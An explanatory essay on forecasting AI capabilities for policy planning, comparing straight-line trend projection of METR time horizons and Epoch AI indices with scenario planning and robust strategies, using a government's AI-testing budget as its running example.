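# Simple Trend Projection, Scenarios and Robust Strategies for an Uncertain AI Future

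## Three ways to plan when the course of AI is uncertain

Planning for artificial intelligence (AI) means committing money and staff and writing laws before anyone knows how capable AI systems will be when the plans take effect. Governments, companies and research funders can handle this uncertainty in broadly three ways. They can extend a measured trend, work out in detail how events might unfold, either as a story or as a model of causes, or look for a course of action that would work tolerably well however AI develops.

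Suppose a government must decide how much to spend by 2030 on the staff, computers and test problems it needs to find out what new AI systems can do and whether they are dangerous. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) urged public funders to expand this testing capacity and keep it outside the companies that build the systems. But the government still has to set a budget, and the right amount depends on what systems there will be to test.

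Straight-line projection extends a past trend at its past rate. A planner using it extends the recorded growth in AI capabilities to 2030 and sizes the testing body for the systems projected for that year. This gives a number with a margin of error.

A planner who works with scenarios might write two accounts of the years to 2030. In one, AI systems take over much of AI research, developers keep their strongest systems for internal use, and well-paid public testers have nothing to test because no law gives them access. In the other, progress slows, and the testers check ordinary products for hospitals and banks. The planner learns more from these accounts about what to spend the budget on than about how large it should be.

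The third option is a robust strategy, which performs acceptably across a wide range of futures but may not be the best in any of them. The planner tests candidate budgets against many futures and looks for the ones in which each budget fails badly. The result might be a modest permanent staff, contracts that allow quick expansion, and a rule for when to expand. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that could trigger expansion, including AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

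### The medium term

The year 2030 falls in the medium term, roughly one to ten years ahead, which is awkward to plan for. Planners can usually assume that present conditions will hold for a few months, but over several years those conditions, including the pace of AI progress, may change. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent four researchers to the AI developer Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. They concluded that progress there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the figure. If it is even roughly right, a plan that assumed the earlier pace is already out of date.

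Yet a planner looking only ten years ahead can't ignore present trends. The standard example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. The pattern held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express. Anyone who had dismissed it early on because a decade was a long time would have been badly wrong about the next decade's computers.

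### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the quantity is H₀ today and the doubling time is T, then after a time t it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T).

With a doubling time of six months, 5 becomes 10 after half a year, 20 after a year and 80 after two years.

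Growth of this kind is hard to read on an ordinary chart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, listed the length of software task, in human working time, that successive AI models could complete: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On a chart 18 centimetres tall with 12 hours at the top, o1 would sit one centimetre above the floor and GPT-4 one millimetre. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios instead, so the step from 4 minutes to 40 takes up as much room as the step from 40 minutes to 400. Taking logarithms of the equation above gives

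log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/T,

which is a straight line with slope 1/T. Steady exponential growth therefore looks straight on such a chart, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

### METR's time horizon

Lee's figures come from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to describe what AI systems can do in terms of human abilities, because it was unclear what scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) meant in practice.

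METR sets out the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead. An AI agent, which is a model with software tools that let it act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. To the agent's successes and failures METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time h rises. In symbols,

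P(success) = σ(a − b log h), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

METR estimates a and b separately for each agent. The curve passes through 50% where log h = a/b, and that value of h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The name is easy to misread. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

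The longest time horizons are based on little data. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. Lee pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March METR (2026) explained that a correction to the statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and by May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

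### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Combining benchmarks helps because models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, which then can't be used to tell good models from better ones. Models from different years also often haven't been tested on any of the same benchmarks.

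Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b a measure of how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α_b = 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. They then searched for the values that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never sat the same test can still be compared, through the other models that sat both tests.

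By mid-2026 the index drew on Epoch AI's results from 41 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI's linear scale matches a straight line on METR's logarithmic one. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, and chose it for simplicity. Critics also have doubts about METR's measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), for example, questions whether human time is the best label for a task's difficulty.

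### A number for the planner

With these tools the planner can extend the trend line to 2030. At the end of 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR reported three doubling times, each fitted to a different set of years. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures, assuming 2,000 hours in a working year, and are not METR's forecasts.

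| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in five years | 50% time horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 9.3 | 3,200 hours (1.6 working years) |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 13.9 | 79,000 hours (39 working years) |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 20.5 | 7.5 million hours (3,750 working years) |

Changing only the starting year changes the result more than two-thousandfold, and the bottom row has no clear meaning because nobody can time a person on a task of that length. The top row is still informative because, even at the slowest of the three rates, one human attempt at a task as long as the horizon would take more than a year and a half. A testing body could not just keep hiring people to set the comparison times, so the planner would have to pay for some other method.

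### Forecasts, scenarios and causal models

A forecast is a claim about what will happen that is specific enough to check later, preferably with a probability. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* contains a small one. Its author started from the same five hours, noted that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and projected somewhat under 20 hours for the end of 2026. Because recent growth looked faster, the author raised the median guess to 24 hours and gave about a one-in-five chance to a result below 15 hours.

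A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. Its writer need not believe it will happen. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat AI forecasts in much the same way.

A causal model forecasts progress from its assumed drivers and their interactions, while a projection uses only the past path of the outcome. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend in a straight line to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warned that this projection did not account for what had been driving the trend. If investment in computing halved, their projection would not change, but a causal model that included investment would give a different forecast.

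The drawback is that someone has to supply the inputs. The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, also maintains a model of AI timelines that allows for faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. METR (2026) found that the model's output is highly sensitive to how much shorter each doubling is, and there is little data on this.

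### How branching multiplies futures

Scenarios and causal models both have to contend with the number of possible futures, which doubles with each yes-or-no question. Suppose the testing budget depends on whether the present pace of progress lasts until 2030, whether developers let public testers examine their strongest systems, whether the law requires tests before release, whether AI systems can do most of the testing work themselves, and whether allied governments share their results. These five questions produce 32 possible futures, and ten would produce 1,024.

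Each added question also makes any single future less likely. If the planner is 80% sure of each of the five answers, and the answers are independent, the most likely future has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% each, the probability is about 8%. Real answers are seldom independent, which somewhat reduces the number of plausible futures. For example, a law that requires tests would probably also give outsiders more access to developers' work. A planner may also find that 20 of the 32 futures call for much the same budget, in which case it hardly matters which of the 20 occurs.

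### Risk and deep uncertainty

Those percentages are useful only if the planner has reliable probabilities. An insurer with decades of accident records knows fairly well how many drivers will crash next year, even though it cannot know which ones. This is risk in the narrow sense. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes.

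Forecasts of advanced AI look much more like a case of deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues cite surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and others. Between one survey and the next, a year later, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the gap between those two dates is reasonable, because automation also needs businesses to adopt the machines, but rewording the same question could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data reach very different conclusions.

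Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that in such conditions analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. He recommends that experts use several models at once and work with the people affected to look for robust solutions. There are several competing rules for choosing among budgets when people don't agree on the probabilities.

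The three approaches answer partly different questions about the testing budget: what will happen, what could happen, and what to do. A planner needs some answer to each, so people often combine the approaches. Sarma and colleagues, for example, recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios and then preparing for a range of them. They also list time horizons among the indicators for officials to watch, so one planner can extend the METR chart to 2030 while another uses the same chart to decide when to hire more testers.

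## The case for projecting a straight line

People who forecast by extending a trend often admit that they don't fully understand why it has held. They defend the method on the grounds that it assumes very little. It needs only past measurements and the assumption that growth will continue at the same rate, and anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. A detailed model of AI progress also needs estimates of future investment, the pace of research and how much AI systems will speed up their own development. Compared with a straight line, these estimates give a forecaster who dislikes the result much more room to adjust it until it looks reasonable.

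A projection is also easy to check, because it gives a number for a date. Even a planner who distrusts it can use it as a baseline. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field's theory and practice, recommends judging every forecast against a simple benchmark. Meteorologists get credit only for improving on the prediction that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, and most professional stock market forecasters do worse than someone who just uses today's price. For something that has grown steadily for years, the equivalent benchmark is continued growth at the same rate. If an elaborate model of AI progress can't beat that benchmark, the extra work has not made it more accurate.

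### From past measurements to a forecast

The forecaster first chooses a measure that fits the decision. METR's time horizon suits the testing budget, because longer tasks cost more to test. The measure has to mean the same thing throughout the series. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so a forecaster should use horizons that METR calculated from a single version of the set. The forecaster also chooses whether to include every model or only those that set a record when they came out.

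The forecaster next takes logarithms of the values. If the points still curve on the logarithmic scale, a straight line is the wrong shape for them. Otherwise, the forecaster picks the fitting window, the span of past dates used to fit the line, and finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points in that window. The slope gives the doubling time, and extending the line to the target date gives the forecast.

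Suppose that in late November 2025 a planner wanted to know the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, 13 months later. The starting point was about 5 hours. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was about 7 months for the whole period from 2019, with a possible speed-up to 4 months in 2024. The two rates give

5 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours and 5 × 2^(13/4) ≈ 48 hours.

The 24-hour median guess in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* lies between them.

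This result depends mostly on the choice of window. The slower rate would give 48 hours only if the starting point were 13 hours instead of 5, and most people would expect a far smaller error in the latest reading. As with the projections to 2030, these two projections diverge over time, with the ratio between them doubling about every nine months.

This is a problem for the claim that the method leaves little room to steer the answer. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, recommend limiting the problem by using the longest series of valid and relevant data. In their example, a fertility model predicted a rise when fitted to 5 years of data and a fall when fitted to 30. Under this rule, the planner would choose the 7-month doubling time and project 18 hours.

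The rule rests on Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning alone, though. They list the experimental evidence for each of their 28 guidelines, and they list none for this one. The word "relevant" is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks developers have built models in a fundamentally different way since 2024 can say that the older data no longer count. A forecaster can at least choose the window before seeing the projection it gives, and publish the projections from other windows.

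People often skip the last two steps, which are to attach an error range and to state in advance what would count as failure, for example a longest horizon outside the 90% range at the end of 2026. The forecaster also has to say what happens if nobody can measure the outcome. The 18-hour and 48-hour projections are both above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable readings, so METR could not have told which was right without longer tasks.

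### How far off a projection is likely to be

A sensible error range depends on how far similar projections have missed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the costs of technologies. They treated each cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n is a random shock with variance K². The shocks are permanent. After an unusually good year, the cost goes on falling from its new, lower level and does not drift back to the old line. The forecast therefore starts from the latest value and adds the average of the last m yearly changes, once for each year ahead. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is roughly

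K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which would add K² to the variance each year even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The term τ²/m comes from having to estimate the drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. Any error in the yearly rate repeats every year, so over τ years the error grows τ-fold and its variance grows by a factor of τ². The two terms are equal when τ equals m, when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from having the wrong rate. A forecaster with few data points also has to estimate K itself, which makes large misses more common than the formula implies.

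K varies a lot between technologies. Using natural logarithms, Farmer and Lafond estimated it at 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, the fastest improver in their data. Both values can be applied to the 18-hour projection by treating the years since 2019 as six yearly changes. If time horizons grew as steadily as transistor costs fell, a range of one standard deviation either way would run from about 14 to 24 hours. If they were as erratic as DNA sequencing costs, it would run from about 7 to 46 hours, almost reaching the projection with the 4-month doubling time. Six yearly changes are too few to tell which value is closer to the right one for AI. But technologies in the data that improved faster generally had noisier paths, so a planner should probably lean towards a wide range for AI.

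Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts, which forecast past data using only earlier data. They gathered cost data for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For the other 53, which included hard disks, polyester fibre and Japanese beer, they went back to each past year, fitted the trend to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

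The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones, which the simple formula ignores. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the spread of errors matched their prediction well. A planner using the simple formula would need to widen the error range by about 40%. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, although progress over longer periods tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Forecasts based on more years of past data were also more accurate, up to 16 years, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. This provides some of the experimental support that Armstrong and colleagues lacked for the advice to use long series.

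These are good results for such a simple method, but the choice of technologies makes them look somewhat better than they should. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Their data also cover costs, and a benchmark of AI ability may behave differently. They present the method as a baseline for judging other forecasts and expect models that include factors such as research spending and patents to do better.

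### Whether to bend the line

Many forecasters think that a straight line promises too much growth over long periods, so they damp the trend, which means that each step adds a little less growth than the one before. The damped forecast for h steps ahead is

ŷ(T+h) = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) b,

where ℓ is the current level, b the current growth per step and φ a number between 0 and 1. With φ = 1 the forecast is the ordinary straight line. With any smaller value it flattens out, and it never passes ℓ + φb/(1−φ). According to *7.2 Trend methods*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, forecasters usually keep φ between 0.8 and 0.98, because damping has a very strong effect below that.

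Small changes in φ matter here too. When φ is applied in monthly steps to the logarithm of the 5-hour horizon, with a 4-month doubling time, φ = 0.98 lowers the 13-month projection from 48 hours to about 36. With φ = 0.9, the projection falls to 16 hours, and the projected horizon never passes 24 hours.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and population series from an earlier forecasting competition. Damping made little difference one step ahead, but at 18 steps ahead it reduced the average error from 24.8% to 21.7%. Their method estimates φ from the data, so it damps erratic series heavily and steady ones very little. In a smaller sample, most of the yearly series had strong trends, and the method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series and did no better than a straight line. METR's series looks more like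 those yearly series than like monthly sales figures. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, still recommends trying a damped trend first, but he accepts that it may forecast too little growth where a trend is strong.

Armstrong and colleagues argue more broadly that forecasters should be conservative, a principle they call the Golden Rule. By their definition, a conservative forecast agrees with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about which forecasting methods work. They originally defined conservatism as forecasting less change when uncertainty was high, but dropped that definition because a forecast of little change isn't cautious when everything known about the situation points to a large one.

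This usually favours damping. In eight papers that compared forecasts with and without it, damping unstable trends reduced errors by 12% on average. But Armstrong and colleagues would not have damped Moore's law, because it had held for half a century and its causes seemed likely to persist.

But when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, they recommend damping the trend towards zero or averaging it with trends in similar cases. This advice applies to a planner who fits a line to AI data since 2024 and extends it to 2030. Gardner thinks it is too cautious. When he forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, mergers and rule changes often leave him with less relevant history than the period he has to forecast, but strong reasons to expect growth. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, like the main ideas but warn against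 applying them automatically, because no single method of extrapolation suits every problem.

Forecasters can also predict too early that a trend will level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on AI trends, gives several examples. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stall. Early in 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that they would flatten, but the next model released did not fit the prediction. The essay accepts that every exponential trend ends eventually, but criticizes forecasters who assume that the end has come just when they are doing their analysis.

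Fitting an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the data does not solve this, because the early part of the curve contains little information about where it will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that before growth has started to slow, the estimated ceiling tends to be about twice the current level, whatever that level is, and the true ceiling is often far higher. The paper recommends treating such an estimate as a lower bound.

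Still, straight-line projection has also failed for solar power. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, which will not happen. They had warned that production seems more likely than cost to stray from an exponential path. For AI, it is reasonable to use the undamped line for projections of a year or two and to show a damped version beside it for anything longer.

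### Straight lines for AI capability

Ho and colleagues applied the method to the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used only models that set a record on release, and found that the best score rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended this rate for three years and projected a score of about 4.4 for October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

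A score of 4.4 means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues converted it into a time horizon. They did this with a second straight line, which they had fitted to models with both a capability score C and a METR time horizon:

time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58).

The paper gets its projection of 17 weeks by converting capability into a time horizon, which magnifies small differences. A tenth of a unit of capability makes the horizon about 45% longer. The paper gives the expected three-year gain as 1.65 units in one place and 1.8 in another, and the larger figure gives a horizon 1.7 times as long as the smaller one. A 17-week horizon is also far longer than that of any model in the data, so the planner has to trust both lines well outside the range where anyone has checked them.

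Ho and colleagues also tested their method on past data. A projection made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, because developers then began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues chose that date as close to the worst case, so the small error is encouraging. But this is only one test, and it covers one year, whereas they used the method to project three years ahead. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, partly to get better-founded error ranges.

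In a recorded conversation in 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI extended the group's trends to 2030 and then, more speculatively, to 2040. They started with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which had been growing about fivefold a year for the largest models. Edelman projected slower growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year, because some of the earlier growth had come from training models for longer, and developers are reluctant to wait much more than half a year for a result.

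They still expected a training run of 10^29 operations by the end of the decade, about a thousand times the size of those in 2025. That is roughly fourfold growth a year, so even two people extending the same trend in one conversation did not settle on a single rate.

Sevilla and Edelman had no trend line linking compute to what models would be able to do, so they relied on judgement. They expected capable agents and AI systems that write most code. They thought the most likely outcome was that AI would solve one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030, with guidance from human experts. One of them would not have been surprised to see AI solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, within five years.

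They also discussed economic growth of 10% a year by 2035, and joked that economists would call this insane while people in AI would find it far too low. One of them said that by 2040 "my forecasting fails". This is a fair description of the method's limits, because by then small differences in the rate have such large effects that the result depends almost entirely on which rate the forecaster chose.

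The more modest projections are more useful. *What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, projects that by 2030 AI systems will write scientific software from plain descriptions, help mathematicians put proofs into a form that computers can check, and answer hard questions about biology procedures. Owen adds that effects on society may lag well behind, and by different amounts in different fields, with software development, for instance, changing faster than drug development.

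Another projection can be checked within weeks. Epoch AI extended past trends and estimated that developers will have trained about 30 notable models with more than 10^26 operations each by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first such model in its data was Grok-3, from February 2025. Some AI laws apply only to models above a compute threshold, so a regulator could use these estimates to decide how many staff to hire.

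### Nearcasts and hand-drawn curves

Two other methods are as restrained as projecting a straight line but use even less mathematics. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed one he called nearcasting. The planner assumes that the key event, such as the arrival of AI that dramatically speeds up science, happens soon in a world otherwise much like today's, then asks what people should do about it.

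In Karnofsky's main example, a fictional company called Magma expects to be able to build such a system within about a year. It can delay by 6 to 24 months to make the system safer without a rival overtaking it. Developers still train models broadly as they do today, and the economy has not changed much. With these points fixed, he can ask concrete questions about which safety measures Magma should take and when it should release the system.

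Making a nearcast doesn't mean predicting when the event will happen, or even that it will probably happen soon. Karnofsky gives other reasons for starting from today's world. People know it better than any future one, so they can be more specific about it. If powerful AI arrives soon, there will be little time to think once it is close, so preparing for that case is especially valuable. A planner who repeats the exercise every year can also see how the advice changes.

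Karnofsky's example works somewhat like the weather forecaster's baseline, since it assumes that everything except AI stays as it is today. This assumption is also its main weakness, because if the world has hardly changed a year before such powerful AI arrives, AI progress in that last year must be extremely abrupt. Karnofsky says that reality will probably differ from his example in this respect, and he concedes that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures.

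In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight proposes forecasting with hand-drawn curves instead of complicated models. He had examined the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario and the technical arguments about which curve it should use, and began to wonder how much the mathematics was contributing. In his method, the forecaster looks at the past data and draws many continuations by hand, each a guess at how things might really go. The probability of reaching some level by a given date is the share of curves that pass it by then. If 15 out of 50 curves reach a one-month time horizon by the end of 2028, the forecaster's probability is 30%.

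The advantage is that the curves can have any shape. A forecaster who thinks progress might stall for a year and then jump can draw that without finding a matching equation. The drawing also makes it obvious that the forecast is a judgement, which can be harder to see in an equation.

Drawing curves by hand gives up much of what people like about straight lines. Two forecasters with the same data will draw different curves, and nobody can check why. Someone who sees all the curves together may arrange them into a pleasing fan instead of treating each as a separate guess. Showing one curve at a time helps with that, but it can't stop people from drawing the future they want. Hand-drawn curves are probably most useful as a check on a formal model. If the model's range looks far too narrow beside them, the forecaster should find out why.

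### Extrapolation without an explanation

Critics of trend projection, some of them drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, object that extending a trend without knowing its cause is a blind guess. Share prices rose steadily during the dot-com boom, and a forecaster looking only at the chart would have had no warning of the crash. These critics argue that a forecaster needs a theory of why a trend exists before predicting whether it will last.

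The objection is too strong. A forecast with a known error rate is more than a blind guess, even if the forecaster can't explain the trend. Farmer and Lafond didn't know the particular causes of progress behind any of their forecasts, yet their errors were about as large as they predicted.

The objection has more force when the forecaster chooses which series to extend. Someone who wants to know when AI will automate most work could extend the trend in AI chip sales and get an early date. Someone else could extend measured gains in productivity and, if those were flat, conclude that it will never happen. Both lines might fit their data well. To choose between them, the forecaster needs some idea of how chips, abilities and work are connected, which is already a small causal theory. Edelman also used a causal theory when she expected growth in training compute to slow.

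*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* agrees that it is best to understand the process behind a trend, and proposes Lindy's law as a default for people who don't. Under this law, a trend of unknown cause has an even chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted. If the trend in AI has lasted 7 years, the chance that it continues for at least t more years is 7/(7 + t), so the chance that it ends within two years is about 22%.

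This at least gives the planner a probability, but that probability depends on the date from which the trend's age is counted. The essay counts from 2019, around when models began to grow rapidly in size. By its own reasoning, though, it should count from the last change in the trend, and METR's figures suggest that the doubling time became shorter in 2024. Counting from then, the chance of another change within two years is 50%. For a testing budget that runs to 2030, about four years away, the chance that the present rate lasts is 64% counting from 2019 and 33% counting from 2024. The planner again has to choose a window, and neither figure shows whether the next change would be a speed-up or a slowdown.

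## The case for detailed scenarios and causal models

To judge whether the next change in the trend will be a speed-up or a slowdown, the planner has to ask what drives it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and their colleagues, describes several factors that could bend METR's trend line. Growth would slow if developers ran short of chips, money, electricity or staff, and speed up if AI systems did more of the AI research. Each doubling of the time horizon could also be easier than the last, because a system that can finish a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one.

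Kokotajlo applied this kind of reasoning to the faster growth since 2024. He thought a very plausible cause was that developers had begun to spend far more computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power for training, because developers could not then keep scaling it up at the same pace. Simple trend projection cannot take account of an argument like this, which is probably the best reason to go beyond it. The argument may still be wrong. Kokotajlo was writing in December 2025, and if METR's estimate from inside Anthropic is correct, progress there has since sped up.

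People who go beyond extending a trend line do at least three different things. Scenario planners write several futures, usually without probabilities, and see how a plan would do in each. Scenario forecasters write one detailed path and offer it as their best guess. Causal modellers put the assumed drivers of progress into equations and run them many times to get a spread of dates. Calling a story improbable is a valid objection to a scenario forecast, but not to a set of planning scenarios, whose writers never called any of them probable.

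### Scenario planning, from oil to AI

Herman Kahn and others at RAND wrote scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s, but the method became famous mainly through the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led a planning team in the early 1970s. Oil companies usually planned from forecasts of demand, which had risen steadily for decades. Wack's team looked instead at the governments of the exporting countries. Some of them would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they would do better to leave oil in the ground. The team gave Shell's managers a scenario in which these governments held back supply and the price jumped. The price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973 to 1974.

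Shell is reputed to have adjusted faster than its rivals, but that is one company's success, and nobody recorded the companies whose scenarios didn't help.

In the most common version of the method, the planner picks two very uncertain questions that matter a great deal to the decision. Each question gets two possible answers, which combine to give four futures. For the testing budget, one question might be whether AI systems speed up AI research at least threefold, and the other whether the major powers sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The four futures could then look like this.

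| | Binding agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **AI speeds up research at least threefold** | Testers check compliance for many governments, on systems that change every few weeks | Developers race and keep their best systems in-house, so testers need legal access more than money |
| **No such speed-up** | A permanent staff can keep up with the models, and most of the work is routine inspection | Testers check ordinary products for hospitals and banks |

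The planner writes a short history of how the world reached each box in the table, then asks what the testing body would need there. The table's weakness is that it covers only two questions, so it leaves out other things that matter to the testers, such as whether anyone can download a powerful model.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wanted more than two dimensions for its scenarios of advanced AI. It listed 25 developments that could change major decisions, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped mass unemployment, for instance, because that depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Both questions in the table above come from the nine.

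CFG turned each development into a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact definition. An agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions sign it, including the United States, the European Union and China. Automated AI research counts if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold, so METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic would not count.

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG removed those it judged inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. To save effort, it looked for pairs and triplets of answers that had these problems instead of reviewing all 512 sets. One rule excludes a full-scale race between the American and Chinese governments if AI can't yet automate AI research, on the grounds that neither government would see enough at stake. Another excludes a developer with a one-year lead over all others if the United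 States is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement.

CFG describes four such rules, and applying them leaves 210 of the 512 sets. CFG's staff then discussed the remaining sets and, with comments from outside experts, sorted them into about ten typical futures.

So most of the narrowing came from judgement, and some of the judgements are debatable. Governments have raced for weapons that nobody had yet built, and they might do the same for automated AI research. CFG also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It accepted that these were plausible but thought futures with misuse mattered more for policy. That choice is sensible for testing plans, but it means the share of CFG's scenarios that go badly is not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is.

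### How *AI 2027* came about

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed instead to predict correctly, and presented the scenario as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like.

Many of the scenario's quantities come from past trends. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and in the scenario its imaginary successor, Agent-1, takes 4 × 10²⁷, 200 times as many. But no trend shows how a president would react to the theft of an AI system, so for questions like that the authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which players act as governments, companies and others and decide what to do as events unfold. They also had comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI and its governance, as well as Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI.

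The authors used their judgement to combine all this, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they had no particular ending in mind, which is easier to believe because each period had to follow from the one before. Later they wrote a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same starting point. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

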